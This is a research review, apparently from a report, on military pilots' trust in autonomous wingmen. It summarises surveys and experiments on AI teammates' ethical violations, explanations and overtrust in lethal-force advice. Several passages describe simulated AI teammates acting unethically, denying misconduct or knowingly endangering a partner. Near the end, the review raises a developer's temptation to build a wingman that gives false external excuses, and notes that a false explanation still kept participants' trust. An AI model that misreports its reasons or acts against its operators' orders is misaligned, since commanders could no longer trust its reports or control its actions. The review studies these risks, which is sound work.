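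In a separate online survey, 74 F-16 pilots, averaging 1,700 flight hours, rated their trust in different kinds of human wingman on a seven-point scale. They trusted an unfamiliar, inexperienced wingman least, an unfamiliar but experienced one more, and a familiar, experienced one most. A new CCA is also unfamiliar and inexperienced when it joins a squadron, so a newly arrived lieutenant from another base would be a fairer comparison than a colleague of five years. Much of the gap between pilots' trust in the CCA and their trust in the long-standing colleague would reflect familiarity and shrink with time.

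Flying together is the obvious way to close that part of the gap. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute proposes that naval aviators earn certifications with their machines, either in the squadrons that prepare them for a particular aircraft or in operational units. It also suggests starting earlier, with an autonomous aircraft as flight lead while students in the T-6 trainer learn to hold formation. The machine would fly a fixed circuit or follow an instructor's commands. Students would gain useful evidence that it holds a steady course, but they would learn almost nothing about how it would act near a village.

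### What would make a machine teammate credible

The fighter pilots had named barriers to trust. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (March 2023) also asked what would promote it. The researchers, who work for the American company Sonalysts, wanted to build a simulated task for research on training people to work with AI. They modelled it on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a US military concept for linking the sensors and forces of every service in one network. They sent the survey to 13 fellow employees with military backgrounds and command experience, and 12 completed it. Several gave naval examples, but the researchers had chosen them for their knowledge of command, not as aircrew.

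They had little or no experience with autonomous agents. Five said they used no autonomous systems. The others mentioned examples such as recommendation software, car safety and navigation systems, and basic automation aboard ships.

In answer to an open question about what would lead them to trust a machine teammate, three of the 12 mentioned understanding its decision logic, which was the most common answer. Two wanted transparency about data, two wanted a history of good performance, and two wanted the machine to signal when a problem was "out of bounds", meaning outside what it could handle. One asked for a way to see the raw sensor data. In the case of the undetected bus, a pilot who had time to look at the camera picture might have spotted what the software missed.

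Two respondents said that actions that looked erratic or plainly wrong would damage their trust, and one named surprise. Others cited faulty information, bias, and acting without a human's involvement. An explanation could help with surprise, but it would not correct faulty information and might make it more persuasive.

The respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that machine teammates in the simulated task should have certain features. Notifying teammates of progress and changes of state had the highest average, 4.67, followed by accepting guidance as conditions and priorities change, at 4.50. Four others tied at 4.25: acknowledging inputs, following a chain of command, reporting status accurately, and calibrating people's trust by warning them not to rely on the machine where it was likely to fail.

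In the open question, people most often brought up the machine's reasoning, which is level 2 of the scheme by Chen and colleagues. When they rated a ready-made list, they gave their highest marks to progress reports, which belong to level 1. The order of the ratings deserves little weight. With 12 respondents, the gap between 4.67 and 4.25 is five points in total, so it would close if five people each moved one step on the scale. The researchers had also taken the features from earlier literature, and few people would disagree that a teammate should report its status accurately. The question was whether a research simulator needed the feature, and someone could agree with that without expecting the feature to change their own trust.

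Respondents were more sceptical in their comments than in their ratings. One was "not a fan" of having a human on the loop and wanted one in the loop for any decision about weapons or navigation, or any that could lead to injury or death. A CCA under general orders chooses its own path, so this person would object to the basic arrangement. Another believed the law would never allow a machine to replace a human in controlling fire. Among the machine's features, the proposed ability to swap roles with humans divided respondents most. The most common answer was to disagree, but every point on the scale received at least one response.

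Some respondents wanted to hold machines to the same standards as people, and one wanted them to behave as much like a human teammate as possible. But the group also asked for far more than anyone expects of a person, including analysing several dense streams of data at once, limiting both false alarms and misses, and resisting bad data. A machine that made the ordinary mistakes of a good human wingman would therefore probably have disappointed them.

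### Officers and cadets on lethal force

None of this shows how much weight people give to ethics when it competes with winning. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, tried to measure that with a survey experiment. In October 2023 he recruited nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The services draw their future generals and admirals from this group, but it was not a sample of aircrew. The officers read about a war between the United States and an enemy of similar strength, in which American forces used a hypothetical new AI-enabled military technology.

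Each officer saw nine versions of the story. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes of the technology, including whether it was used for strikes or for gathering intelligence, whether a human supervised it, how precise it was, how many civilians died and what oversight applied. After each version, the officer rated their trust in partnering with the technology from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust). To isolate the effect of human supervision, for example, the analysis compares the mean rating of all the versions in which a human supervised the machine with the mean of those in which it was fully autonomous. Because the other attributes were set at random, their effects should roughly cancel out.

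Inferring people's priorities from their ratings has an advantage over asking what matters to them, because few officers would tell an interviewer that civilian deaths do not concern them. Here the officers never had to rank civilian deaths against success, and the researcher could work out the ranking from how their ratings changed.

The officers were sceptical overall. They trusted the technology more when it was not lethal, a human supervised it and it rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more when it spared civilians, protected friendly forces and contributed to the mission, but their trust fell sharply when it carried out lethal strikes autonomously. One officer wanted better than 95% accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Another would distrust a system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but would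 accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

Officers also trusted the technology more when its use complied with international law, even in versions of the story where the technology contributed more to the mission. A lack of oversight lowered their trust even in versions where China or Russia was adopting similar systems. In the terms of the agent-deed-consequence model, the officers responded to the deed as well as its consequences. Lushenko takes this as evidence against experts who consider moral concerns fairly unimportant to whether the US military adopts autonomous weapons.

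Lushenko defines trust as a belief that a new capability will perform as expected, but the officers' ratings may not measure that belief. Whether a strike is lawful has no obvious bearing on whether the weapon will work, so officers who lowered their rating for an unlawful use were probably expressing something else, such as disapproval or reluctance to take part. The ratings are still useful, because a squadron commander deciding whether to fly with CCAs would care about reluctance at least as much as about doubts over performance. But they are a poor guide to whether an officer would rely on the machine in a fight.

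In November 2023 Lushenko gave the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students as officers. The cadets were more trusting than the war-college officers and more willing to work with a system that misidentified targets more often, particularly if it contributed most to the mission. He describes them as digital natives and rejects the usual assumption that the young are simply too optimistic about technology. Age is only one possible reason for the gap. The officers had perhaps two decades of service and may have seen targets misidentified, while the cadets had yet to command anyone. Today's cadets will grow more cautious as they rise if the gap comes from experience, but not if it comes from upbringing.

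These results suggest that, for a flight lead, the job given to a CCA could matter as much as the aircraft itself. Officers had more trust in the features a CCA would have when jamming radar or carrying sensors under supervision, and least in the combination it would have when choosing and attacking targets alone. In a similar finding from 2017, recounted by Lushenko, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that troops who direct air strikes from the ground preferred crewed aircraft to drones when friendly forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding, and the preference was not about autonomy, because those drones had remote human pilots.

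### How far the answers can carry

Small interview studies can easily miss an opinion altogether. Suppose one pilot in ten holds a certain view, and researchers choose 14 pilots at random. Each pilot has a 0.9 chance of not holding it, so the chance that none of the 14 does is

0.9<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. For a view held by one pilot in five the chance drops to about 4%, and for one held by one in fifty it is about 75%. Fourteen interviews will therefore nearly always turn up the common opinions in an air force and will usually miss the rare ones. With 166 pilots, the chance of missing even the one-in-fifty view is only about 3.5%.

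Those figures assume that everyone who holds a view mentions it. If pilots who hold the one-in-ten view mention it only half the time, the chance that 14 interviews miss it rises to about 49%. This weakens the larger study more than its size would suggest, because its interviewers asked for the *biggest* barrier, in a short conversation that was mostly about something else. A pilot with strong views on bombing near civilians might still answer "workload", since workload would be a problem on every flight. Lopez and colleagues asked about ethics directly, so their pilots' interest in ethics is compatible with the fighter pilots' emphasis on workload. Neither finding shows which concern would matter more when a squadron decides whether to take a CCA along.

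Small samples are even worse at measuring how common a view is. If seven of 14 randomly chosen pilots held an opinion, the usual 95% confidence interval for its share among all pilots would run from about 23% to 77%. Three of 12 people mentioned decision logic to McCarthy and colleagues, which would correspond to between about 5% and 57% of a wider population. The parental role is therefore best read as a way of thinking that some Air Force pilots have. Nobody seems to have run a survey to find out whether most of them share it.

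None of these researchers sampled at random from the whole force. If pilots who dislike the idea of a robot wingman tend not to volunteer, interviewing more volunteers does not help. Lushenko calls his officers a convenience sample. Each gave nine ratings, for a total of more than 800. Comparisons between stories are more precise because they can be made within each officer's own ratings, but the ratings still come from fewer than 100 people at two colleges.

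The larger weakness is that people were judging descriptions of systems. The 74 F-16 pilots who rated human wingmen also rated how comfortable they would be with aircraft systems that monitored them. Their ratings were moderate and much the same whether the system measured their heart rate or changed its behaviour according to their brain activity. The researchers suspected that the descriptions were too vague to provoke strong reactions. The descriptions did not say what sensors the pilot would have to wear or whether the data could end a flying career. "An autonomous wingman that responds to commands" is similarly vague, and pilots may picture anything from a film robot to a slightly better autopilot.

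Pilots' answers about trust can shift easily. After the 166 interviews, most of the pilots had a chance to talk to an expert on the air-collision system, who showed them a test video of it working as two aircraft passed close together at high speed. The interviewers noticed an almost immediate effect on the pilots' trust, though they did not measure it. They warned that videos of successes could make inexperienced people trust a system too much, and recommended showing its failures as well. Even so, a short video seems to have moved operational fighter pilots who had named their biggest objection minutes earlier. Months of flying with a CCA could move them much further, in either direction. What pilots say they trust can also differ from what they hand over to a machine in the cockpit.

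## Experiments on unethical acts by a machine teammate

An experimenter can have a machine break a moral rule in front of people and then measure their trust in it, whereas an interviewer can ask pilots how they would feel if this happened. Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina have run several experiments of this kind with small teams on simulated missions. Other groups have tested whether people forgive a mistake more easily than a deliberate choice, whether they follow a machine's advice about killing, and how they divide the blame when a shared task fails. Most participants were students, cadets or members of the public, and none of the studies set out to recruit military aircrew.

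### Misconduct in a team of three

Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, put 40 teams of two participants and one autonomous teammate through three missions in a simulated task. In every mission the machine acted ethically or unethically, then either apologised or issued a denial.

Participants with an unethical machine teammate trusted both the machine and the team as a whole less. They rated the machine as much less ethical, so they noticed the misconduct. But the misconduct made no difference to the team's score, and the unethical machines had shorter times. Participants therefore probably didn't lose trust just because the machine had hurt their score. A squadron that judged its CCAs by mission results alone could miss this sort of misconduct, or even reward it.

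Neither the apology nor the denial restored trust. The machine always offered one or the other, so the experiment could not show whether trust would have been even lower if the machine had said nothing instead of apologizing.

An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this finding. Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, also teamed two people with a machine for three missions, and a confederate of the researchers secretly played the machine. Unethical acts affected nearly every measure of trust, but by the third mission trust in the machine had returned to its level in the first. This is weak evidence of recovery, because the researchers measured trust after each mission, so an unethical machine had presumably misbehaved once before the first measurement. Trust may have returned to an already lowered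 level, or people may have got used to the machine.

In the same experiment, the machine's conduct mostly did not affect how much participants trusted their human teammate, but they reported less fear, paranoia and scepticism about that person when the machine behaved ethically. If pilots react the same way, misconduct by a CCA could also make a flight lead somewhat warier of the human wingmen.

*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, which includes the laboratory task described earlier, also has a study based on written scenarios. Participants read about a machine that recommended actions that followed or broke a set of ethical principles. Breaches lowered participants' ratings of the machine's ethics and their trust in it, but the type of breach affected only the ethics ratings. A squadron that handed out a trust questionnaire after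 an incident might therefore learn that aircrew disapproved but not how serious they thought the breach was.

In the second study, participants worked with a simulated machine that committed ethical violations, and then discussed it in focus groups. They thought worse of it and trusted it less, but said it could still be trusted to perform tasks. This fits the distinction between ability and integrity. A flight lead might stop sending a CCA near villages but keep using it to jam radars, a job that needs little moral restraint. One weakness of focus groups is that people hear one another's answers and may drift towards agreement, although pilots in a squadron also talk to each other.

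### Mistakes and deliberate choices

These experiments compared a machine that behaved badly with one that behaved well, but none compared a breach of principle with a malfunction that did the same damage. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), a study supported by the Dutch Ministry of Defence, came closer to doing so.

The 44 participants were students, mostly Dutch and about 23 years old on average. Each played a scout on two reconnaissance missions in a computer game, following a partner who could detect buried explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the participants and a four-legged robot for the other half. An experimenter in the next room controlled both characters but let participants believe that the robot was autonomous.

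The partner first steered the participant safely around one explosive. Later in the mission, a second one went off a few metres ahead, startling the participant but doing no harm. In one mission, the partner then admitted failing to advise the participant correctly and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that the participant had been in danger.

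Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission. These are the averages for human and robot partners combined:

| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Mistake: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistake: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
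| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered trust by a similar amount in both missions, as expected, because nobody yet knew its cause. After the partner blamed a weak sensor, trust in its benevolence and integrity returned almost to starting levels, and trust in its ability partly recovered. When the partner said it had taken the risk on purpose, trust in its ability recovered a little, trust in its integrity hardly changed, and trust in its benevolence fell further. In a debrief, a true account of a deliberate choice could therefore lower a flight lead's trust in the machine's benevolence below its level after the event. Calibrated trust may require that drop if the machine would make the same choice again.

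The wording complicates this because only the partner that made a mistake admitted to failing, and Kox and colleagues suggest that the admission may have worked as an apology. The other partner gave a reason for its choice but never said the choice was wrong. A version of the experiment in which it called the fast route a bad decision would help show whether participants minded the choice itself or the lack of regret.

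Some participants also distinguished between the partner and its sensor, saying for instance that the human had trusted his device. People made the same kind of distinction for robots, even though a robot's sensor is part of the robot. Pilots may well do this too, since they already treat input errors differently from bad decisions in debriefs.

Kox and colleagues expected people to judge humans and robots differently but found no difference. The study could easily have missed one, because each group had only 22 people and both partners were game characters that could speak but not take in speech. Participants liked the partner less when its act was explained as a deliberate choice, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly between the two explanations. A flight lead might likewise resent a CCA's action and still take it on a mission the next day.

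### Advice about whom to sacrifice

A machine can also do moral damage by persuading a person to act, without acting itself. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested this on 62 US Air Force Academy cadets, with an average age of 19. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets a robot adviser with a humanlike face and 21 a human adviser. Both kinds of adviser gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. Unusually, the cadets had worked with their adviser for three months before the test, in a command-and-control simulation that was part of a military strategy course.

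After the final simulation, each cadet read about a war in which soldiers, civilians or some of both had to die. Of the five options, option 1 sacrificed all the soldiers and saved all the civilians, option 5 did the reverse, and the other three split the deaths between the two groups. Each option came with approximate casualty figures, and sacrificing the civilians gave the lowest total.

The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after the adviser recommended, in writing, minimising total deaths, which favoured option 5. They made their third and final choice after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favoured option 1.

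Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The median answer moved from 2 to 3, so the typical cadet ended up in the middle, not all the way at sacrificing the civilians. When the adviser reversed the recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again. Of the 30, 16 finished with their original answer and 14 with a different one.

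The researchers describe those 14 as having integrated the advice into a lasting change. But only one cadet in the study finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of the 14 must have finished more protective of civilians than they began. The first recommendation therefore had almost no lasting effect. The second may have lasted because it suited the cadets' values or because it came last, and the study cannot separate these explanations because every cadet received the advice in the same order.

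The figures for robots and humans (49% and 48%) are nearly identical, but the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends roughly 25 percentage points in either direction. Also, no group reconsidered the dilemma without an adviser. Some cadets might have changed their answers if a printed card had pointed out which option killed the fewest people.

The cadets' written reasons changed along with their choices. After the first recommendation, 49% mentioned reducing total deaths or completing the mission and 33% mentioned protecting civilians. After the second, the figures were 22% and 57%. Mentions of a soldier's duty to accept the risks of war rose from 14% to 29%, though the increase was not statistically significant. One cadet chose a compromise because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

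Cadets advised by a robot were more likely than those advised by a human to question whether their adviser understood morality at all. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets who rejected a human's advice objected to the person or the opinion; one wrote, "He's an idiot." The two groups still changed their answers at about the same rate.

No more than 8% of the explanations at either stage said the cadet was just following the adviser. *Robots in the moral loop* takes this as a sign that the cadets were not obeying blindly. This is weak evidence, because a cadet who adopted both the robot's answer and its argument would probably write down the argument as his own. In a debrief, a pilot could similarly give a good reason for a strike without mentioning that it came from the machine.

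### Following bad advice on lethal force

Unlike the cadets' dilemma, the task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had a correct answer. A robot gave participants advice on the task, but the advice was worthless.

In the first of two experiments, 135 people took part in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision belonged to the participant, but it had not mentioned that it would agree or disagree at random.

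People's first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the implied decision about whether to kill in 61.9%, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds.

Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it had been good at the task. Suppose that it is right with probability *r*, that the person is right 72% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the robot is

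0.28*r* / (0.28*r* + 0.72(1 − *r*))

When a robot that is right 90% of the time disagrees with a participant, the chance that the robot is right is about 78%, so switching to its answer would be wise. If the robot answers at random, the chance is 28%. Switching helps only if the robot is more accurate than the person, and participants had no evidence that it was, because nobody told them whether earlier answers had been correct. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch.

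Participants kept some judgement of their own. Accuracy would have dropped to about 46% if they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, but it stayed higher because they were more willing to switch when their first answer had been wrong. They were also less willing to switch after identifying a target as civilian, and those who switched had been less confident to begin with. Switching did not make them more confident, so they seem to have deferred while still in doubt.

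It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one. Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not design the task to imitate real military targeting. A pilot would normally have other sensors, rules of engagement and someone to call. But a pilot who briefly sees an ambiguous image from a CCA miles ahead would share the participants' main difficulty of having little other information.

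Given these results and the Clemson experiments, apologies have a smaller role than one might expect. People lose trust in a machine once they see it do wrong, so an apology has no lost trust to repair when they cannot see that the machine's advice is wrong. They may then keep following that advice.

### Rank and blame

A CCA would fly under a flight lead's command, and its junior position may affect how pilots treat its advice and its failures. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) varied the rank of a machine teammate in a simplified air-traffic game. The 31 participants, recruited through Facebook, guided aircraft past a danger zone in 24 short rounds. The teammate recommended routes, and the researchers counted accepting a recommendation as trust, which this report calls reliance.

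Every participant held a two-star rank. The teammate wore one, two or three stars and looked either human or mechanical. Some aircraft carried passengers and others carried supplies. The teammate's recommendations had the same error rates throughout, so its rank and appearance had no bearing on how reliable it was.

Lower rank and a more human appearance both increased trust in the teammate, and participants accepted more of the blame when the team failed. Gall and Stanton had expected people to accept more advice from a senior humanlike teammate, as they might from a senior officer. The result for blame agrees with the lending experiments. The result for trust suggests that giving a CCA a friendly voice could make pilots follow it more often without making it any more accurate. However, the teammate's rank was shown by stars on a cartoon shirt, which carry none of the authority of military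 rank. The team's failure to land an aircraft in a game was also a failure of ability and broke no moral rule.

Other research shows that people are quite willing to blame machines. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* presented a military scenario to people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and found that they blamed a human–robot team about as much as a team of two humans. What the machine is called may also matter. Gall and Stanton summarise an earlier experiment about a strike that would stop a terrorist attack but put a child at risk. In the experiment, 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about an AI agent, but only 51% were comfortable blaming an autonomous drone. Participants also blamed a human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either. If aircrew judge in the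 same way, a CCA that holds fire might be criticised less than a human wingman who did the same.

### Unethical, or just bad for the mission?

A pilot might distrust a CCA after a breach because the act was unethical or because it hurt the mission. This difference matters to a squadron because improving the CCA's success rate would address only the second reason.

The 40-team experiment best separates trust from performance. The unethical machines did not lower the team's score and had shorter times, but people trusted the ethical machines more. However, participants gave up very little for the machine's good behaviour. No participant in any of these experiments had to trust a machine whose principles had put them in danger, as a CCA might by declining to fire on a missile battery.

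In the Dutch study, the partner's deliberate choice arguably served the mission, because the scouts had instructions to search quickly as well as thoroughly. The choice put the participant at risk, so the drop in perceived benevolence may reflect the participant's self-interest more than a moral objection. The partner also disobeyed no order, unlike a CCA that fires on civilians after the flight lead has told it to spare them.

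The other designs do less to separate misconduct from poor performance. In the drone game, killing civilians was both immoral and an error in the task. The air-traffic game included failure without misconduct. The cadets weighed soldiers' lives against civilians', with no separate measure of whether the mission succeeded.

A cleaner experiment would have four groups. The machine would either obey or break a rule about protecting civilians, and in each case the mission would succeed for one group and fail for the other. Comparing the two groups whose missions succeeded would show how much the breach itself reduced trust. Comparing the two groups whose machines obeyed would show how people respond when a machine obeys the rule but the mission fails, which is probably the hardest case for squadrons.

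### From students and cadets to pilots

Some evidence suggests that military training changes how people respond to machine advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants made an initial judgement in a target-identification task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets took part in May 2025, and the public had done the same experiment earlier.

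The cadets were less prone than the public to automation bias, relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and their trust was better calibrated. Training is a plausible reason, because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. But the academy also selects its students, fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, and the public answered earlier, when people were less used to AI. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference.

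Ignoring a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after their ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Training pilots to be suspicious of machine advice in general would therefore be a poor remedy for overtrust.

Pilots could defer to a machine less than the participants did, or forgive it more. They have far more practice at judging targets than first-time players of a drone game, and in that game the more confident players held out against the robot more often. But the pilots whom Lopez and colleagues interviewed expected to be tolerant of a machine that was still developing, whereas the Clemson teams lost trust within a few simulated missions. Those teams had not helped to train their machine and had no reason to feel parental towards it. A pilot who had spent months testing a CCA might be more forgiving,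 or might take the breach more personally.

The Air Force Academy cadets are perhaps the nearest match to military aircrew, since some of them may go on to fly. But they were teenagers who had never commanded a formation, and they had three months before the dilemma to get to know a robot adviser that never did anything wrong in front of them. The study shows that people can still change their minds on a machine's advice after getting to know it, but it did not test how the cadets would have reacted if the robot had done something wrong to them during those months.

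Running the same experiment on civilians and military personnel can show how far civilian results apply to the military. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) did this with a simulated house search. Their machine gave incorrect advice, which is a failure of ability. Repeating the comparison with aircrew and a machine that knowingly breaks an order would test more directly whether pilots react to a breach of principle as students do.

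## Experiments on explanations after unexpected behaviour

An autonomous teammate can surprise a pilot without doing anything wrong. A CCA that turns off its briefed route may have a faulty sensor, or it may have detected a threat unknown at the briefing, and both turns look the same from the flight lead's cockpit. The pilots whom Lopez and colleagues interviewed wanted to understand a machine's processing. Several experiments have tested how people respond when a machine explains its actions, but the participants were mostly students, video game players and volunteers recruited online, so the results are at best a rough guide to how aircrew would respond.

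### A robot leaves its planned route

Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, showed 148 people online videos of a search-and-rescue robot. In the first video the robot followed its planned search path, and in the second it left the path. A person and the robot held a debriefing after each search. The second debriefing had four versions, which differed in how the robot accounted for what it had done.

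Participants trusted the robot less after it left the path, and they rated its ability, benevolence and integrity lower. The explanations that best limited the fall in trust attributed the change of course to something the robot had detected in its surroundings. Such a reason suggests both that the robot's sensors were working and that the plan was out of date.

Participants also shifted responsibility from the human to the robot once it left the path. This fits the lending experiments, in which blame seemed to depend on how much autonomy people thought the AI had. But these participants only watched a video. A flight lead who had given a CCA its task might find it harder to shift responsibility to it.

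Most earlier research on trust repair focused on apologies, but *Explanations and trust* points out that an unexpected act may not be an error. Suppose a CCA leaves its route because a new missile battery covers the way ahead. An apology would suggest that the turn was a mistake, and the flight lead might order the aircraft back into the battery's range. In the debrief, the squadron might look for a fault in software that had worked properly. An explanation would at least let the lead judge whether the turn was sensible. An apology would be appropriate if the CCA was right to turn but failed to report it, because that failure is a real fault.

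The search robot gave its reasons after the search. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) tested a reason given at the moment a robot's behaviour changed. Their 82 participants, with an average age of about 24, followed a four-legged robot through a computer game. They had to reach a drop zone before a helicopter arrived with supplies and, along the way, count barrels that might be bombs. The researchers told participants to keep strictly to the planned route, which matched the helicopter pilot's plan.

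On a practice run, the robot led participants over a bridge. On the real mission, it left that route early and turned towards a riverbed they could not yet see. For half of the participants, it turned in silence. The other half, who had heard short progress reports throughout, were told that the robot had detected a faster route because the river had dried up.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Just after the turn, those with the talking robot rated it 1.2 points higher on average than those with the silent one. The two groups' ratings had not differed on the practice run, even though the talking robot gave progress reports there too, so talking alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The experiment cannot show whether participants needed the reason for the turn or whether a warning that the robot was about to turn would have been enough.

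Half of each group then learned that the shortcut had got them there two minutes early, and the rest that quicksand had blocked the crossing and the mission had failed. By the end, trust was 1.6 points higher after a success than after a failure, while the talking robot's advantage had shrunk to 0.8 points. In their later paper on the buried explosives, Kox and colleagues describe earlier research in which people judged humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their results. The river experiment is consistent with the finding about machines.

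For the participants who met quicksand, the robot's explanation was also wrong, because the river had not fully dried up. Yet Kox and colleagues found no sign that the explanation helped these participants' trust less than it helped the trust of those who crossed safely. Each of the four groups had only 20 or 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The result still suggests that a CCA could keep some of a pilot's trust by giving a reason that later turns out to be false.

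The explanation did not increase the workload participants reported. But they had little to do except walk and count barrels, while a fighter pilot would hear the same sentence when flying, listening to the radio and tracking an enemy.

### A robot declines an order

A robot refusing an order is a more serious surprise than a robot changing route, because the person has just said what they want. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through the game, the robot did not come when the player called it, because it was helping someone out of the building. The player could not see this happening, and the robot came back after 30 seconds.

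Half of the players received the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot couldn't come yet because it had to help someone evacuate first. These are the players' average answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, when asked how much they trusted the robot:

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Explanation | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

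The explanation hardly reduced the initial fall in trust. But over the rest of the game, when the robot was working normally again, trust almost fully recovered among the players who knew its reason. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to the rejection and only later weigh the reason. If flight leads do the same, a good explanation might not stop one from pulling a CCA back in the first minute, but it could affect whether the lead wants it on the next sortie.

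The evidence for that recovery is weaker than it appears in the table. Players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and their scores fell almost equally, by 6.4 points with the curt message and 5.8 with the explanation. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but that does not establish a difference between them. "I'm busy" is also a fairly rude message to receive during a fire, so some of the gap in the table may reflect its rudeness.

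The robot also had an unusually good reason. A flight lead would probably also forgive a CCA that declined to help because it was rescuing someone, but might not forgive one that declined because it was still photographing a bridge. In the explosives experiment, participants judged their partner less benevolent after it told them it had knowingly risked their safety. Hearing a reason therefore seems to help when people approve of it, and can hurt when they do not.

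Webb and colleagues describe a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained itself. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed something external, and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity. A developer who chose explanations by their effect on trust would therefore be tempted to build a CCA that blamed something external, such as the weather, whether or not that was the real cause.

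### Does more explanation help?

The comparisons so far have been between some explanation and little or none. A designer also has to decide how many of the three levels in Chen and colleagues' scheme to include: the action alone, the action and the reasons for it, or the action, the reasons and a forecast.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested the effect of showing 131 Australian students more of an automated adviser's reasoning. On each of 200 simulated missions, the student chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The adviser recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, students saw only how the adviser weighted the three factors. For the other half, they also saw how it had scored each vehicle, which conditions (such as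 rain) it had considered, and how much it expected each condition to matter.

Among students who saw no confidence labels, the fuller display raised acceptance of good advice from 85% to 91%. Rejection of bad advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%. Since 75% of recommendations were good, correct decisions rose from about 82% to about 86%. Students also decided about a second faster and reported a lower workload.

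The benefit looks less impressive given that these students had chosen correctly 84% of the time on practice missions without the adviser. The comparison is rough because they had less experience then and no advice to read, but an adviser that showed only its weightings seems not to have improved their choices.

Surprisingly, students did not catch more bad advice with the fuller display, even though it made the mistakes visible. If the adviser had overlooked the rain, its graph lacked the rain symbol, and a student could find the omission by checking the map. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not examine such information closely enough to verify the advice. A pilot who sees a detailed justification from a CCA may likewise be reassured by the detail without checking it.

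About half of the students also saw a label showing whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them, accurately, that the adviser was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% of the time when somewhat confident. The labels changed the students' decisions but did not improve them overall. Students caught 74% of the bad recommendations when confidence was lower and 64% when it was higher, but they also rejected more of the good ones when it was lower.

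Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found no benefit from confidence figures either. In one of their experiments, 56 American students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an imperfect adviser. Those who saw its confidence figures followed its turn recommendations 75% of the time, against 72% for those who did not, a difference small enough to be chance. This may be because the figures were a poor guide to the adviser's accuracy. The advice was wrong in 41% of the hardest cases and never wrong in the easiest, but the figures ranged only from 65% to 80%, so a student could see 78% beside advice that was certain to be right.

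In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, by contrast, information about uncertainty did help. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that this was a different kind of information. The display in Mercado's experiment named the uncertain condition, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed by an unknown amount, while a confidence label rates the advice as a whole. A pilot who knows that the doubt is about fog can look out of the window, but one who sees only "60% confident" does not know what to check.

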